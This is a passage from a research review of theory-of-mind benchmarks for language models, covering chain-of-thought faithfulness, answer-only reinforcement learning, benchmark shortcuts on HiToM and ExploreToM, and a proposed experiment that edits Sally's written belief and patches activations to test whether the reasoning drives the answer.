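Shinoda and colleagues attribute the gains partly to more faithful reasoning. To test this, they took questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly with both prefills and had GPT-4o mini choose the more faithful reply. On ToMATO, it preferred the "shoes" reply in 18.2% of cases and the "step by step" reply in 14.3%, and called the rest a tie. It tended to prefer the "shoes" reply more often on the types of question where accuracy had improved more. Reasoning length predicted the gains less well, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more reasoning effort does not reliably raise accuracy.

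However, GPT-4o mini's instructions were to consider how truthful each reply was, solve the question itself and look for mistakes, so it judged whether the reasoning was correct and convincing, not whether it was faithful. Its preferences also don't always match the gains in accuracy. For Llama 3 70B on ToMBench, GPT-4o mini preferred the "step by step" reply slightly more often, although the "shoes" prefill was almost 7 points more accurate.

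### Training that rewards only the answer

If a test required a model to write out good reasoning about beliefs, training the model to pass it should also improve that reasoning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3,200 training questions came from ExploreToM and the program that generated HiToM. The models were rewarded for correct answers and for following the required format for their reasoning and answers, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

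The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the HiToM benchmark rose from 40.67% to 79.17%, while its replies became 88.4% shorter. This model and the smallest one often just repeated the answer or imitated the prompt's structure. Those replies can't have contained the steps that led to the answer.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate how consistent the reasoning was and how well it matched the story on 600 questions about fourth-order beliefs. None of the training questions went beyond the third order.

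| Model | Accuracy | Rated quality, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.67% | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o | 46.17% | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 27.50% | 0.423 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 88.17% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (long-input version), before training | 17.83% | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (long-input version), after training | 94.50% | 0.717 |

The trained 3B model beat DeepSeek V3 by almost 30 points, even though the 3B model's reasoning was much weaker. Its replies became shorter but their rated quality rose, so it poorly fits Lu and colleagues' description that reasoning "collapsed" in models of this size or smaller.

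They also gave the trained models' reasoning to GPT-4o mini, after removing the last sentence, which often stated the answer. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.33% with reasoning from the 7B model and to 55.83% with reasoning from the 3B model. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, but this does not show that the 7B and 3B models used that information themselves.

Training on the right answers alone, with no reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. On HiToM, the standard 7B model scored 87.33% this way, compared with 83.33% after reinforcement learning. Models evidently don't need to write out what each character believes to do well on these tests.

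Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, argue that the problem lies in the tests. On HiToM, a rule that answers with the object's location at the moment the outermost character leaves gets 95% of the questions right. The outermost character in "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks the beans are?" is Nathan. They also found shortcuts in ExploreToM, so both sources of Lu and colleagues' training questions had this weakness.

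On OpenToM, a set of stories in which the researchers found no such shortcuts, Qwen2.5 7B scored 89.14% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, 78.71% after reinforcement learning without it, and 83.14% after training on answers alone. More than half of the 10-point gap between the two reinforcement learning results comes from one of the seven question types, which asks about a character's attitude. On the other six, which ask where things are and what follows from moving them, the average gap was 5.5 points.

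These results show that training a model to reason in writing can help it answer, but they don't show that a particular answer followed from the written reasoning. In about 15% of its errors, the trained model chose the wrong option after logically correct reasoning.

### Changing what Sally thinks

A more direct test is to change what the model's written reasoning says a character believes, then let the model continue from the edited text. No published study appears to have done this, so the design below is a proposal. It applies the general edit test to one sentence about what Sally thinks.

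The nearest experiments changed something else:

- *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) altered beliefs that a purpose-built model stores as numbers between 0 and 1. Reversing the confident ones greatly changed the actions the model predicted, while reversing those near 0.5 had very little effect.
- Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, attached reasons to the answer options for Jev, a model that selects an option instead of writing text. On questions it had previously got right, its accuracy was 96.4% without reasons and 96.8% with neutral text. Swapping the reasons for a right and a wrong answer cut it to 25.3%. Jev had not written these reasons itself.
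- Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, edited steps that Qwen3 models had written, but on puzzles that involved looking up made-up words.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's method suits belief stories well because each edit should lead to a particular new answer. A changed answer could mean only that the edit disrupted the model, but the model is much less likely to give the predicted answer by accident.

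Suppose the story is:

> Sally puts her marble in the basket and goes to the park. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. The drawer is empty. Ben left his keys in the basket this morning.

The prompt asks where Sally will look for her marble and tells the model to state what Ben and Sally each believe before it answers. The model writes:

> Anne moved the marble while Sally was away. Ben thinks his keys are in the basket. Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

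The tester then follows these steps:

1. Keep the runs in which the model states Sally's belief correctly and answers "basket".
2. Change "basket" to "box" in the sentence about Sally, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.
3. Go back to the original reasoning, change "basket" to "box" in the sentence about Ben instead, and again let the model continue from there.
4. Continue from the same two points without changing anything, to see how often the answer changes by chance.

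The third step is the edit to an irrelevant sentence, since Ben's keys have nothing to do with the question. This edit introduces the same word as the edit about Sally. Half the prompts should ask for Ben's belief last, so that the two edits come just before the answer equally often.

If the edit about Sally changes the answer to "box" in 64 of 100 stories and the edit about Ben does so in 6, the difference is 58 percentage points. A real test should use many new stories, because the model may have memorized the Sally plot so thoroughly that the edit doesn't affect its answer.

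Using "box" as the new answer has a weakness, because the marble really is in the box. A model confused by the edit might answer with the marble's real location, which would match the prediction even though the model hadn't used the edited sentence. The tester should therefore also try "Sally thinks the marble is in the drawer". The marble was never in the drawer, so the edited sentence is the only likely source of the answer "drawer".

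### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the answer that each explanation predicts after each edit.

| Explanation | Sally: "box" | Sally: "drawer" | Ben: "box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the written belief | Box | Drawer | Basket |
| A hidden computation produces both the sentence and the answer | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Only difficulty links correct reasoning and correct answers | Basket, apart from chance errors | Basket, apart from chance errors | Basket, apart from chance errors |
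| The model repeats the last place it wrote | Box | Drawer | Box, if Ben's sentence comes last |
| Any disruption makes the model fall back on the facts | Box | Box | Box |

The edits can't distinguish a hidden computation from the effect of difficulty, but running the model many times on the same story might, because the difficulty then stays constant. If difficulty is the only link between correct reasoning and correct answers, one should not predict the other across those runs. If correct reasoning still predicts correct answers, the cause could be the written belief or a hidden computation that varies between runs.

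The tester should also make the opposite edit in a true-belief control, where Sally watches Anne through the window, by changing "box" to "basket" in "Sally thinks the marble is in the box". Models tend to favour the original place after the word "thinks", so an edit towards the basket may work more easily than one towards the box. A large effect in only one direction would suggest that this bias contributed to the result.

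A separate edit can test how the model arrived at the written belief. The tester changes "while Sally was away" to "while Sally was watching" and deletes everything after that sentence. If the model then writes that Sally thinks the marble is in the box, and answers "box", both the written belief and the answer depend on what the text says she saw. If it still writes "basket", it may be relying on the original story or on its memory of similar ones.

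### Reading the results

If an edit changes "basket" to "box" in a model's reasoning, the model may still answer "basket". It might explain why it rejects the edit, writing "Wait, Sally was away, so she still thinks it is in the basket". Or it might leave "box" uncorrected and give the same answer. *RFEval* (2026), a test that inserts faulty reasoning into models' output, counts an open correction as faithful and a silent one as unfaithful. Tests that edit beliefs should also record the two cases separately.

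If a tester replaces a model's sentence about Sally's belief with a false one and the answer changes, the model still may not have relied on the original sentence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next. A model could already have "basket" in its activations and switch to "box" only when it reads that Sally thinks the marble is there. The tester should therefore also delete the sentence and make the model answer at once. If it still says "basket", it did not need the sentence, even if a false one can change its answer.

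In Qwen3-4B, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and patched the activations at the written step, replacing them with those from a run in which the model had written the other word. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. The gap between text edits and patching widened to 20 percentage points on the easiest puzzles. Part of a text edit's effect may therefore come from the model detecting the visible change, although patching might also fail to transfer all the relevant information.

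The tester can run the same check on Sally using activations from the true-belief control, where she watches the move and the model itself writes "box" as her belief. The tester patches the activations at that word into the run where the model wrote "basket", leaving the text unchanged. If the answer becomes "box", the model was using the information stored at the written belief. Patching in activations from another "box", such as one in a sentence about Ben's keys, would show whether the effect depends on the word being part of Sally's belief.

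This check requires an open model. Even the text edits require control over part of the model's reply, so Shinoda and colleagues could not use their prefill on OpenAI's models. Open reasoning models allow these edits, but they may state Sally's belief many times before answering. The tester would have to edit the first statement and have the model rewrite everything after it, because any later mention of "basket" could restore the original answer.
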